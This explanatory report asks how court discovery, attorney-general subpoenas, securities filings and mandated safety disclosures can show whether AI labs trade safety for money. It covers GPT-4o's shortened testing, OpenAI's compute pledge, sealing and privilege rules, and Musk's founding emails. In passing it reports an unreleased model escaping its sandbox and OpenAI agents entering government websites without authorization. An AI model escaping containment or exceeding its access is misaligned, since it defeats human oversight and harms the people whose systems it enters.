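# Court discovery, regulatory filings and mandated disclosures as evidence on how AI labs weigh money against safety

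## What the public record can be asked about money and safety

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide largely for themselves how much to spend on safety, how long to test a model before release and which known hazards to accept. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from company announcements, former employees and journalists with anonymous sources. The law requires, or limits the contents of, a smaller body of material: court files, the work of state attorneys general, company accounts, stock-market filings, and the safety documents that developers owe under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Trade-off evidence is any of this material that shows a lab giving up safety resources, testing time or caution for money or speed, or giving up money or speed for safety.

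### One week of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o, for a long time the default model in ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. How long the company tested it beforehand is now at issue in a lawsuit. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, killed herself in July 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, and her mother is suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that chief executive Sam Altman learned that Google planned to unveil a rival model on 14 May, moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before, and overruled safety staff who asked for more time. According to the complaint, this cut testing to a week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4.

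To know whether money shaped that week, an outsider would want the launch schedule from before the change, the message that changed it, and the safety team's request and the answer it got. They would also want the test results available on launch day and some idea of what another month of testing would have found. Carrier's lawyers cite newspapers for their account of the launch.

The original source is a Washington Post report of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post anonymously that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, called the timing "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's spokesman conceded the launch had been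 stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

Some of the complaint's most striking quotations are about a model other than GPT-4o. Carrier's lawyers say a tester called GPT-4o's shortened testing "reckless", citing a Financial Times report of April 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* attributes that remark to a tester working at the time of the report. TechBriefly (2025) attributes a companion quotation, about testing having been more thorough when the technology mattered less, to someone testing o3, which OpenAI released almost a year after GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* shows that the contrast between six months of testing and a few days is also between GPT-4 and o3.

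The suit by Adam Raine's family also claims that the GPT-4o launch was rushed. The family's lawyers wrote that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Florida's attorney general repeats the claim, along with the "squeezed" remark, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The three complaints probably rely on one newspaper story, so they are not independent evidence for the claim, though the story may well be true.

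### Resources, time and accepted risk

A lab can trade safety for money by giving safety work fewer resources or less time, or by accepting more risk. Each tradeoff requires different evidence.

Resources are the staff, computing power and budget that go to safety work. The best-known dispute concerns OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites sources who say the company never delivered it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), citing a New Yorker article, alleges a share of 1% to 2%, most of it on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. For a company whose stock of chips is growing fast, that could soon be a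 much smaller share of the total, so the alleged shortfall might be tenfold or a good deal less.

Time means how long a lab tests a model before release. The number of days is an imperfect measure, because automation can shorten a test without weakening it. The findings from long tests are more telling. According to TechBriefly, people who evaluated GPT-4 said that some worrying capabilities came to light only after two months. If that is right, a week of testing could miss such capabilities.

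Accepted risk is a known hazard that the company tolerates for the sake of revenue or speed. This is the hardest form to establish because someone at the company must have known about the hazard. A safety framework, the company's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, helps because it states in advance which risks the company has promised not to run. Even so, people can disagree about what the framework requires. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place its framework's safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model, which are meant to catch a model working against its developers' intentions. Experts had made a similar charge in February about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that its framework did not require the safeguards in that case, and a dispute about what the framework requires does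 not reach the question of motive.

### Who has the authority to decide

Lawyers for Raine, Carrier and Florida all allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Raine's lawyers say the staff wanted it to "red-team" the model, meaning to attack it in search of flaws, as Tech Policy Press notes. If Altman did overrule them, it matters whether he had the right to, who could have stopped him and whether they knew. Part of the answer is in company law.

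OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director meets this duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws go further. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can sue over the balance, though once the company lists on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough if that is less. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI given in the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon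 Musk* (2026), 2% is about $17 billion, so a listing would let many more shareholders sue. A board that puts revenue ahead of a particular safety measure may be acting lawfully, and it need not tell the public why.

OpenAI reached this form in stages. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. According to the Florida Attorney General, the company proposed in December 2024 to turn that business into a public benefit corporation free of the nonprofit's oversight. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it completed a restructuring in October 2025 that kept the nonprofit in charge. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the business at closing, appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them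 at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the profit caps were removed. The Fletcher School considers attracting investment the main aim of the change.

The committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI also belongs to the Foundation, and its chair has no vote on the company's board. Formally, then, final authority over safety lies outside the business. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and only internal records could show whether they have ever used that authority against a release the company wanted.

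### What the firm would have done under less pressure

A document that mentions money proves little by itself. The Florida Attorney General quotes a private diary from OpenAI's early years in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote, "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The line shows an appetite for profit but doesn't mention any safety measure that was given up for it. An email from Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, comes closer to showing a tradeoff. He told the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first and safety third. But Leike's team was competing for the resources in question, and his ranking doesn't identify a decision that would have gone the other way if the priorities had been different.

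To say that money shaped a decision is to claim that, with less financial pressure, the firm would have tested longer, spent more, or held the model back. Few documents can establish this counterfactual alone. The best evidence would be a record, made at the time, in which the person deciding weighs the safer option against its cost and rejects it because of the cost. Without such a record, one can compare how the same company handled similar models when it had less to gain from haste. The drop in testing time from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3 suggests that commercial pressure mattered, but other things could also have changed in two years. Staff may have had better tools and more practice, and they could have learned much of what they needed to know about o3 from its predecessors.

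Rivalry is not always about money. A wish to launch one day before Google could come from hopes of revenue, a fight over attention or vanity, and a nonprofit laboratory might have done the same. Governments also influence release dates. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to let the government approve access customer by customer. Someone who saw only the release dates could mistake any resulting delay for the company's own caution.

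The same test applies when a company appears to give up money for safety. OpenAI has done this several times in 2026, by its own account:

- It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after concluding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in its framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- In August it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported.
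- In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

These delays probably cost the company something, so they count as evidence of a trade-off, but how much they cost and what drove them are less clear. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the September delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and shortly after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization. A company that fears regulation or a public scandal has financial reasons to be careful. Less than a week later, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in an essay that he had quit because AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. The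 News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also gives OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, though neither side was speaking under oath.

### Grades of evidence

Press reports and essays like Robinson's are useful mainly for showing where to look. The compelled and regulated sources provide six grades of evidence, which differ in the consequences of getting the facts wrong.

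An **allegation** is a claim by one party to a case, and the standard for making one is low. A lawyer who signs a complaint vouches that its factual claims have support or are likely to have it later, and a judge can punish a lawyer who had no basis at all. The Florida Attorney General vouches from personal knowledge only for the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for what a party believes but does not know first-hand.

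People usually face no penalty for being wrong in a **document written at the time**, such as an email or a set of minutes. They exaggerate in emails and flatter their bosses. The strength of these documents is that the writer was usually not thinking about a lawsuit. Courts do punish people for destroying or forging such documents once a lawsuit is expected.

Someone who lies in **sworn testimony**, either in court or in a deposition (questioning under oath before trial), can be prosecuted for perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. Prosecutors have to prove that the witness deliberately lied about a point that mattered, which is difficult when she says she cannot remember.

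An **audited figure** is a number that outside accountants have checked against a company's books. Investors can sue over a material error in the filing for a share sale, and deliberate falsehood in that filing is a crime. These are the heaviest sanctions on the list, but they apply to a narrow set of facts. Accounting rules do not require a separate line for safety spending, so the most reliable numbers may not show what a lab spends on safety.

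An **undertaking to a regulator** is a promise about future conduct. The penalty is mostly for breaking the promise, and its size depends on the legal instrument. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and covers false statements about catastrophic risk as well as broken commitments.

A **court finding** is what a judge or jury decides after hearing both sides. They face no penalty for a mistaken finding, but it can be appealed. A finding settles only the question the court had to answer. In May 2026, after a three-week trial about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict that Musk had sued too late, the Associated Press reported. That finding covers only whether he met the deadline for suing.

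Higher-graded evidence is not always more informative. A frank email about a launch date could reveal more about a trade-off than a page of audited accounts. A single piece of evidence can also combine grades. When Carrier's lawyers quote trial testimony from a newspaper, they are using sworn testimony selected by a reporter who was not under oath.

### Where the material comes from

| Source, and companies it reaches | Who compels disclosure | Who selects | Who may read it | How late it arrives |
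|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits (mostly OpenAI; copyright suits also reach Anthropic and Meta) | Courts, through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents | Lawyers for both sides, then the judge | The parties; the public sees only what enters the open court file | Often years |
| State attorneys general (OpenAI) | Subpoenas and powers over charities | The attorney general's office and the company | That office, unless it sues or publishes terms | Months, years or never |
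| Company registers and tax returns (Google DeepMind in Britain, OpenAI's nonprofit in the US) | Company and tax law | The company, within fixed forms | Anyone | Roughly 9 to 11 months after the year ends |
| Stock-market filings (OpenAI and Anthropic as newcomers; Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already listed) | Securities law | The company, with its lawyers and auditors | The regulator first, then anyone | For a first listing, at least 15 days before the company starts pitching to investors |
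| SB 53 (large developers of frontier models) | California | The developer | Anyone, for frameworks and model reports; state officials, for incident reports | Around release |
| EU code of practice (companies that sign it) | The EU's AI Act, which the code helps signatories comply with | The developer | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Around release |

Several of these channels have built-in delays. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement for a share sale, and had not decided when to list. Anthropic had disclosed its own move towards a listing a week earlier, according to *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (Associated Press, 2026). When a filing is confidential, the regulator's staff have time to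 ask for changes before investors see it.

Attorneys general have made the requests that bear most directly on how AI labs weigh money against safety. *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (Mealha, 2026) describes a subpoena that one coalition issued in June 2026 for a wide range of documents on how ChatGPT protects its users. A group of Republican attorneys general has asked for records of OpenAI's safety policies, testing procedures and employees' concerns, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Those files could contain the launch schedule, the safety team's request and the reply to it. They become public if an attorney general files them openly in court, but a settlement can keep them in the attorney general's office.

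## How lawsuits make internal documents public, and what they leave out

Suppose a safety lead at an AI company emails an executive to ask for another month of testing, and the executive replies that the model has to ship before a competitor's does. That would be about the best evidence an outsider could get of how the company weighs money against safety. A lawsuit can make such an exchange public, but some documents drop out at every stage between the company's email and the public court file, and the two sides' lawyers choose most of what remains.

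This section describes the stages of a civil case in US federal court. State courts, which hear some of the chatbot suits, have their own, broadly similar rules.

### Writing it down and keeping it

Internal documents leave out anything executives chose to say by phone instead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came out of Musk's trial against OpenAI less embarrassed than Musk or Brockman, partly because he is reluctant to put his thoughts in writing, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class in what not to put in writing*. His messages gave little away even in internal discussions about replacing Altman. Nell Minow, a corporate-governance advocate, told the magazine that executives should assume everything they write will come out. She also warned that too much caution stifles candid debate and leaves no record for anyone who later needs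 to work out what went wrong. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University would rather executives wrote with more discipline, recording the options and the reasons without the snark. A company that took her advice would create the record outsiders want, but its executives would write it knowing that a court might read it.

Internal documents are unreliable for comparing firms or periods because some people write more candidly than others. OpenAI's founders wrote frankly to each other between 2015 and 2018, when they were still allies. Executives who have since seen those emails used in court have good reason to be more guarded. If a lab's files from 2026 contain less damaging material than its files from 2017, its decisions may have improved, or its executives may be discussing sensitive matters by phone instead of in writing.

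A company must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. OpenAI has accused its rival xAI of failing to do so. In August 2025 xAI and X, both Musk's companies, sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone. OpenAI (2026) alleged in a February brief that xAI's staff, from senior leaders down, did business over apps that delete messages automatically. Its main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that Musk set the messages between them to disappear within a week, and that messages with more sensitive information disappeared sooner.

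The witness now works for OpenAI, so their account warrants some caution. xAI denied the accusation, saying it was not aware of any such messages, and OpenAI replied that nobody can be aware of messages that have disappeared. Three months later, xAI's lawyers told the court they were still handing over texts and chats from XChat, Musk's own messaging service, so some messages probably survived.

If the finance chief is right, xAI's surviving files are misleading as well as incomplete, because the most sensitive messages were the first to be lost. A judge who finds that a party destroyed messages to keep them from its opponent can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party, or can even decide the case against it. These remedies protect the opponent but don't recover the messages. In Twitter's 2022 suit against Musk, a Delaware court concluded that people on his side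 had probably let relevant messages auto-delete, and that those messages were permanently lost.

### Finding it

Even if an email about testing still exists, it will be found only if someone searches the right mailbox. The parties agree on search terms and on a list of custodians, the people whose files the company will search. The company doing the searching generally picks the custodians, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of 13 May in the iPhone case. An opponent who wants to add someone has to show that the person's files are likely to hold something relevant and unique. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray added Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, on that basis but refused to add Tim Cook, because Musk's companies had not explained what Cook's files would contain that Federighi's would not.

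Executives can't avoid a search just by using a different account. Ray ordered a search of Musk's email at Tesla and SpaceX, and the district judge rejected xAI's attempt to keep those emails out, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. Employees' personal accounts are more contested. In its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked for their employees' private messages on X. OpenAI answered that it did not control those messages, because California law bars employers from requesting access to employees' social media. The magistrate judge still granted part of the request, according to SDNY Blog.

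Rule 26 in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the likely benefit against the burden and expense, considering the money at stake, the importance of the issues and each side's resources and access to information. The rule does not list the public's interest in a document as a factor. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of 22 January, Ray refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code. He accepted that the code "would be of great interest" to Musk's companies, but found that it had no bearing on whether Apple had unlawfully shut out their chatbot, Grok.

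The same case shows how this filter can remove safety material. Musk's companies asked for the files of Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's superalignment team. The court refused because Leike had not worked on the Apple deal and had left OpenAI in 2024, according to 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*. Musk's companies also wanted all of Apple's documents about its rules for employees' use of AI chatbots, arguing that Apple had publicly praised the safety of OpenAI's products while restricting its own staff's use of them. Ray made Apple produce the rules but not the discussions behind them, since Apple might have restricted every AI tool out of general caution. Both rulings are reasonable in an antitrust case, but Leike's files and Apple's internal discussions are good places to look for evidence of people weighing a risk against a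 commercial opportunity.

Whether the email about testing becomes public therefore depends on who is suing and over what. It would be central to a suit like that of Alice Carrier's mother, which alleges a hurried launch, but would probably stay in the company's files in a dispute about access to the iPhone.

Even a plainly relevant document can take years to obtain. MLex (2025) reported that in October 2025 a federal judge upheld an order requiring Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, to produce a memo about Brockman. The board had reviewed that memo before firing Altman in November 2023.

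### Privilege

Privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. A related protection covers documents a party prepares for litigation, although an opponent who has a substantial need for them and no reasonable substitute can sometimes obtain them. A party that withholds a document on either ground must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim.

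A plaintiff's lawyer can still question the safety lead under oath about the underlying facts, such as how long the tests lasted. But if the safety lead had asked the company's lawyer whether a short test would expose the company to lawsuits, that exchange would probably stay secret. This makes it even harder to prove that a company knowingly accepted a risk, because companies are especially likely to discuss known hazards with their lawyers.

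Companies may also be tempted to disclose the favourable part of a lawyer's work and withhold the rest. Musk accused OpenAI of doing this with the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell the jury that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm.

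### Protective orders and sealing

Once a company hands a document over, the other side's lawyers can read it, but the public usually cannot. Most of this material is covered by a protective order, which limits who may see or use what the parties exchange. A judge can issue one for "good cause", such as protecting trade secrets. In practice the parties often draft the order together, and each side marks its own documents as confidential and can apply that label broadly. xAI marked its first answers about disappearing messages "outside counsel's eyes only", so OpenAI could only describe them in its public brief.

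The public's right to see a document begins when someone files it with the court. Even then, a party can ask the court to keep it out of public view by sealing it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, uses two tests for deciding these requests.

The foundational case on sealing court records is *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). Kenneth Kamakana, a police officer, said that his department had moved him out of an elite unit for reporting other officers' misconduct. The case settled, and a newspaper asked for the sealed records. The city objected that releasing them would endanger informants and hinder police work, but the court found these arguments too general, according to RCFP's *Public access right trumps parties' secrecy agreement* (2006). Anyone who wants to seal a document attached to a motion that could end the case must give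 "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts. For most other pretrial motions, the court required only good cause. It also warned that parties who write their own protective orders often try to seal a whole case without regard to what the law requires.

Ten years later the court changed when each of the two tests applies. Car owners had sued Chrysler over an allegedly defective part and asked a judge to make the company warn other owners immediately. Because that request could not end the case, the trial judge applied the weaker test and kept the documents sealed. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group*, Owens (2016) held that the strict test, which requires compelling reasons for secrecy, applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related" to the merits. Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented, arguing that the majority had overruled the circuit's own precedent and undermined protective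 orders that companies were entitled to rely on. Owens answered that trial judges already disagreed about such motions, so the outcome should not have surprised Chrysler. Under the newer rule, the strict test covers motions for summary judgment, for class certification and to exclude expert witnesses, according to *Nia v. Bank of America* (2024), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of California.

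Suppose a plaintiff attaches the email about testing to her argument against summary judgment. The company would need a compelling reason to seal it. Embarrassment alone isn't enough, but harm to the company's competitive position from releasing business information can be. A lab could plausibly claim such harm from disclosing its allocation of computing power or its testing methods. Under this strict test, an executive's indiscreet remarks may therefore be more likely to become public than the budgets and schedules that would show what the company gave up.

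Musk's case against OpenAI is a small example of this pattern. In March 2026 Gonzalez Rogers denied most of the two sides' requests to seal papers about the evidence for trial, and let Musk redact only one sentence. In the same order she put off deciding whether Microsoft could redact competitively sensitive information from a damages expert's transcript.

Sealed records can also stay sealed because nobody asks the court to unseal them. In November 2024, a Georgia court sealed part of the file in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit. A law clinic at New York University, which had no stake in the case, asked the court to unseal those records. According to the *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), neither Walters nor OpenAI objected, and the judge granted the request.

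### What a jury may hear

Documents get the most publicity when they come out at trial, but the rules of evidence exclude some of them. The main obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that its contents are true. This rule usually doesn't exclude a company's own emails when its opponent offers them, so a jury could probably see the executive's reply about testing.

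Press reports and the later statements of former staff are harder to get admitted as evidence. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a Wall Street Journal article on Altman's removal and the parts of a former director's deposition that quoted it. She admitted testimony from two former directors about an article in The Economist because they had written it. She also excluded a series of social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. She did not name him, but Leike posted his criticism of OpenAI's safety priorities that day. The courts in the California and Texas cases both had sound legal reasons to leave out what seems to be the same person's evidence about safety.

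What becomes public can also depend on lawyers' tactics and on whether they object in time. In February 2025 Musk's side bid $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about the bid and about xAI's business, and she agreed only in part. She ruled that his involvement in a competitor bore on his credibility and financial incentives, but she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI. She added that if one party "opens the door" to an excluded subject, the other may ask her to reconsider. On 30 April 2026, while OpenAI's lawyers were cross-examining Musk, his own lawyers failed to object to a document. According to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026), this opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the bid, and the trial paused.

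### Settlement

A settlement stops this process at whatever stage it has reached. Documents already filed with the court may still become public, as they did in *Kamakana*. Everything else stays with the lawyers, and protective orders commonly require them to return or destroy it. Anthropic, for instance, settled with book authors in 2025 before a jury had heard the case.

The settlement itself can be secret even from a co-defendant, in which case the public has little chance of seeing it. In September 2026 Musk's companies X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) resolved their claims against Apple in the iPhone case but kept suing OpenAI (Katz 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the terms, arguing that they might undermine the claims against it (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The judge ordered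 the companies to give him a copy to review in private (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

Settlement probably also affects which documents reach trial. A company with a very damaging email has a reason to pay more to settle before anyone reads it out in court, so the worst documents may be under-represented in the public record. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he was too rich to need the money and had a rival business to promote. He also seems to have understood the value of publicity. Fast Company Middle East quotes a text in which he warned that Altman and Brockman would become "the most hated men in America" unless OpenAI settled.

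### Quoting for advantage

Most of the documents that do come out are made public as part of someone's argument. One of the best-known lines from Musk's case, taken from Brockman's private notes, reads, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." "B-corp" refers to a public benefit corporation. Taken alone, the line means that a promise would prove false if the founders soon did something else. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* prints it close to a comment by Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, who said the ruling that sent the case to trial confirmed there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" to Musk. At that stage a judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find for the plaintiff. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had not found that anyone lied, and in the same ruling she rejected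 Musk's claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself.

Plaintiffs also present their account first. Their complaint can quote newspaper articles freely, as the suits over GPT-4o's launch do, even though a judge may later keep those articles from the jury. By then, readers may have seen a claim many times in coverage of the lawsuit and assumed that the lawsuit uncovered it.

Defendants also choose which court papers to publish. OpenAI's website hosts the January order that protected its source code and OpenAI's brief accusing xAI of destroying evidence. Both are genuine court papers, but a reader who relied on OpenAI's copies would see only what OpenAI chose to post.

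Both sides hold the documents they have exchanged, so if Musk's lawyers quote one line of a thread misleadingly, OpenAI's lawyers can produce the rest. The federal rules of evidence also let a party insist that other parts of a document be introduced at the same time when fairness requires it. A document written years before a dispute is also hard to tailor to it, since Brockman could not have known in 2017 what Musk would sue over in 2024. A full thread from before a dispute, which both sides have had the chance to put in context, therefore deserves much more trust than an interview given after the dispute began.

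The parties to a lawsuit are most likely to supply missing context on the questions they are fighting about. Musk and OpenAI both had good reason to supply context on who had promised what about the nonprofit, but neither had much reason to show how many researchers worked on safety in a given year. Musk, who ran a competing lab, might not have welcomed a general inquiry into how AI companies treat safety. Context can also be missing because it was in a phone call, a deleted message or advice from a lawyer.

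### What a damaging document is worth

A plaintiff's lawyers search a company's files for the worst things in them. The documents available are therefore not a random sample and can give a distorted picture of the company, a problem known as a selection effect. Almost any large organisation will have a few embarrassing emails, so finding one may reveal very little.

Suppose two firms have 100,000 documents each. Each document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being damaging at the careful firm and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the careless one. On average, the careful firm has 10 damaging documents and the careless firm has 100. An outsider who doesn't know which firm she is looking at can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the firm is careless than if it is careful. If the ratio is 1, the finding gives her no reason to change her mind about the firm.

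If each document has a chance *p* of being damaging, the chance of finding at least one damaging document among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An exhaustive search of 100,000 documents has a more than 99.99% chance of finding one at either firm. A random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 9.5% chance at the careful firm and a 63% chance at the careless one.

| Finding | Careful firm | Careless firm | Likelihood ratio |
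|---|---|---|---|
| At least one damaging document after an exhaustive search | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% | About 1 |
| At least one in a random sample of 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | About 6.6 |
| At least 20 after an exhaustive search | 0.3% | Almost 100% | About 290 |

An email that would be decent evidence if it turned up in a random sample is almost worthless if someone picked it out after an exhaustive search. Discovery is much closer to an exhaustive search, at least within the files the parties agreed to look through.

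The number of damaging documents can still help distinguish the two firms. The careful firm has only about a 0.3% chance of having 20 or more, while the careless firm is almost certain to have that many. But five shocking exhibits would barely help, because the careful firm has a 97% chance of having at least five damaging documents. To use the count, an outsider needs to know roughly how many damaging documents there were in all and how many documents the lawyers searched. Public court files seldom make either number clear.

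These figures depend on damaging documents occurring independently of each other, which is doubtful for email because one bad decision can produce a long thread. Suppose that damaging documents always come in threads of ten, with the same averages as before. The careful firm now has one damaging thread on average, and its chance of having at least 20 damaging documents rises from 0.3% to about 26%. The likelihood ratio falls from about 290 to less than 4. Counting separate decisions would make more sense than counting emails.

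The calculation also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "damaging". If a plaintiff's lawyer applies a looser standard and counts twice as many documents, the careful firm has about a 53% chance of reaching 20. Comparing two real companies is harder still, because different lawyers searched their files for different purposes. OpenAI has been through far more of this litigation than Google DeepMind, so its list of embarrassing emails would probably be longer even if the two companies behaved equally well.

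## OpenAI's founding emails on money and control, 2015 to 2018

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has probably made more internal documents public than any other case against an AI lab. Many date from before OpenAI had anything to sell. Between 2015 and 2018, Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to each other about how to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, in safe hands. They also argued about who should control it and who would pay for it.

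### How the emails came out

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. Five days later OpenAI (2024) published several of his old emails to show that he had backed its plan to become a for-profit business (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). Musk dropped the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In November, *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) expanded the case to 26 claims. Shivon Zilis worked for Musk and had been his go-between with OpenAI. The Decoder (2024) soon quoted a second batch of emails from the case, and OpenAI responded with a link to its own collection (Insurance Journal, 2024). On 13 December OpenAI (2024) posted a much longer set under the heading "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit".

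In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of several depositions (Heath, 2026, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*). Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's private journal in a brief, and OpenAI published longer extracts on 16 January in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Trial exhibits became public from 29 April, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists them by number.

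Each side released the emails that helped it, and both had plenty to choose from. In Exhibit 12, from November 2015, Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity). In Exhibit 25, from the same month, he preferred a "standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI's December post opens with the Exhibit 25 email.

Some quotations were also cut short. Musk's lawyers wrote that in 2017 he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full call notes, which OpenAI published, he went on to say "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". Judge Gonzalez Rogers used only the philanthropic part in her January ruling, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. At that stage of the case, she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

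### 2015: a second key for dangerous releases

Altman proposed the lab to Musk in a June 2015 email (Exhibit 5) and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would settle hard questions about its use. The researchers would get stock in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman then ran, so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

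In October, Altman suggested a safety board that would start with himself and Musk and might add three others within a year (Exhibit 7). He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

By November the idea had become a draft rule. Altman told Musk in Exhibit 25 that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In his reply, Musk objected that a nonprofit salary combined with Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", and he did not mention the rule.

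If OpenAI had adopted these proposals, it would have committed to putting safety ahead of speed in some cases. But Altman did not explain who would decide that a technology was dangerous or what tests they would use. A board that wanted a release as much as the researchers did could have consented to it.

### The price of hardware

Early doubts about the nonprofit form concerned speed as well as money. In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He wrote in Exhibit 559 that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move", explaining, "Sense of urgency is not as high."

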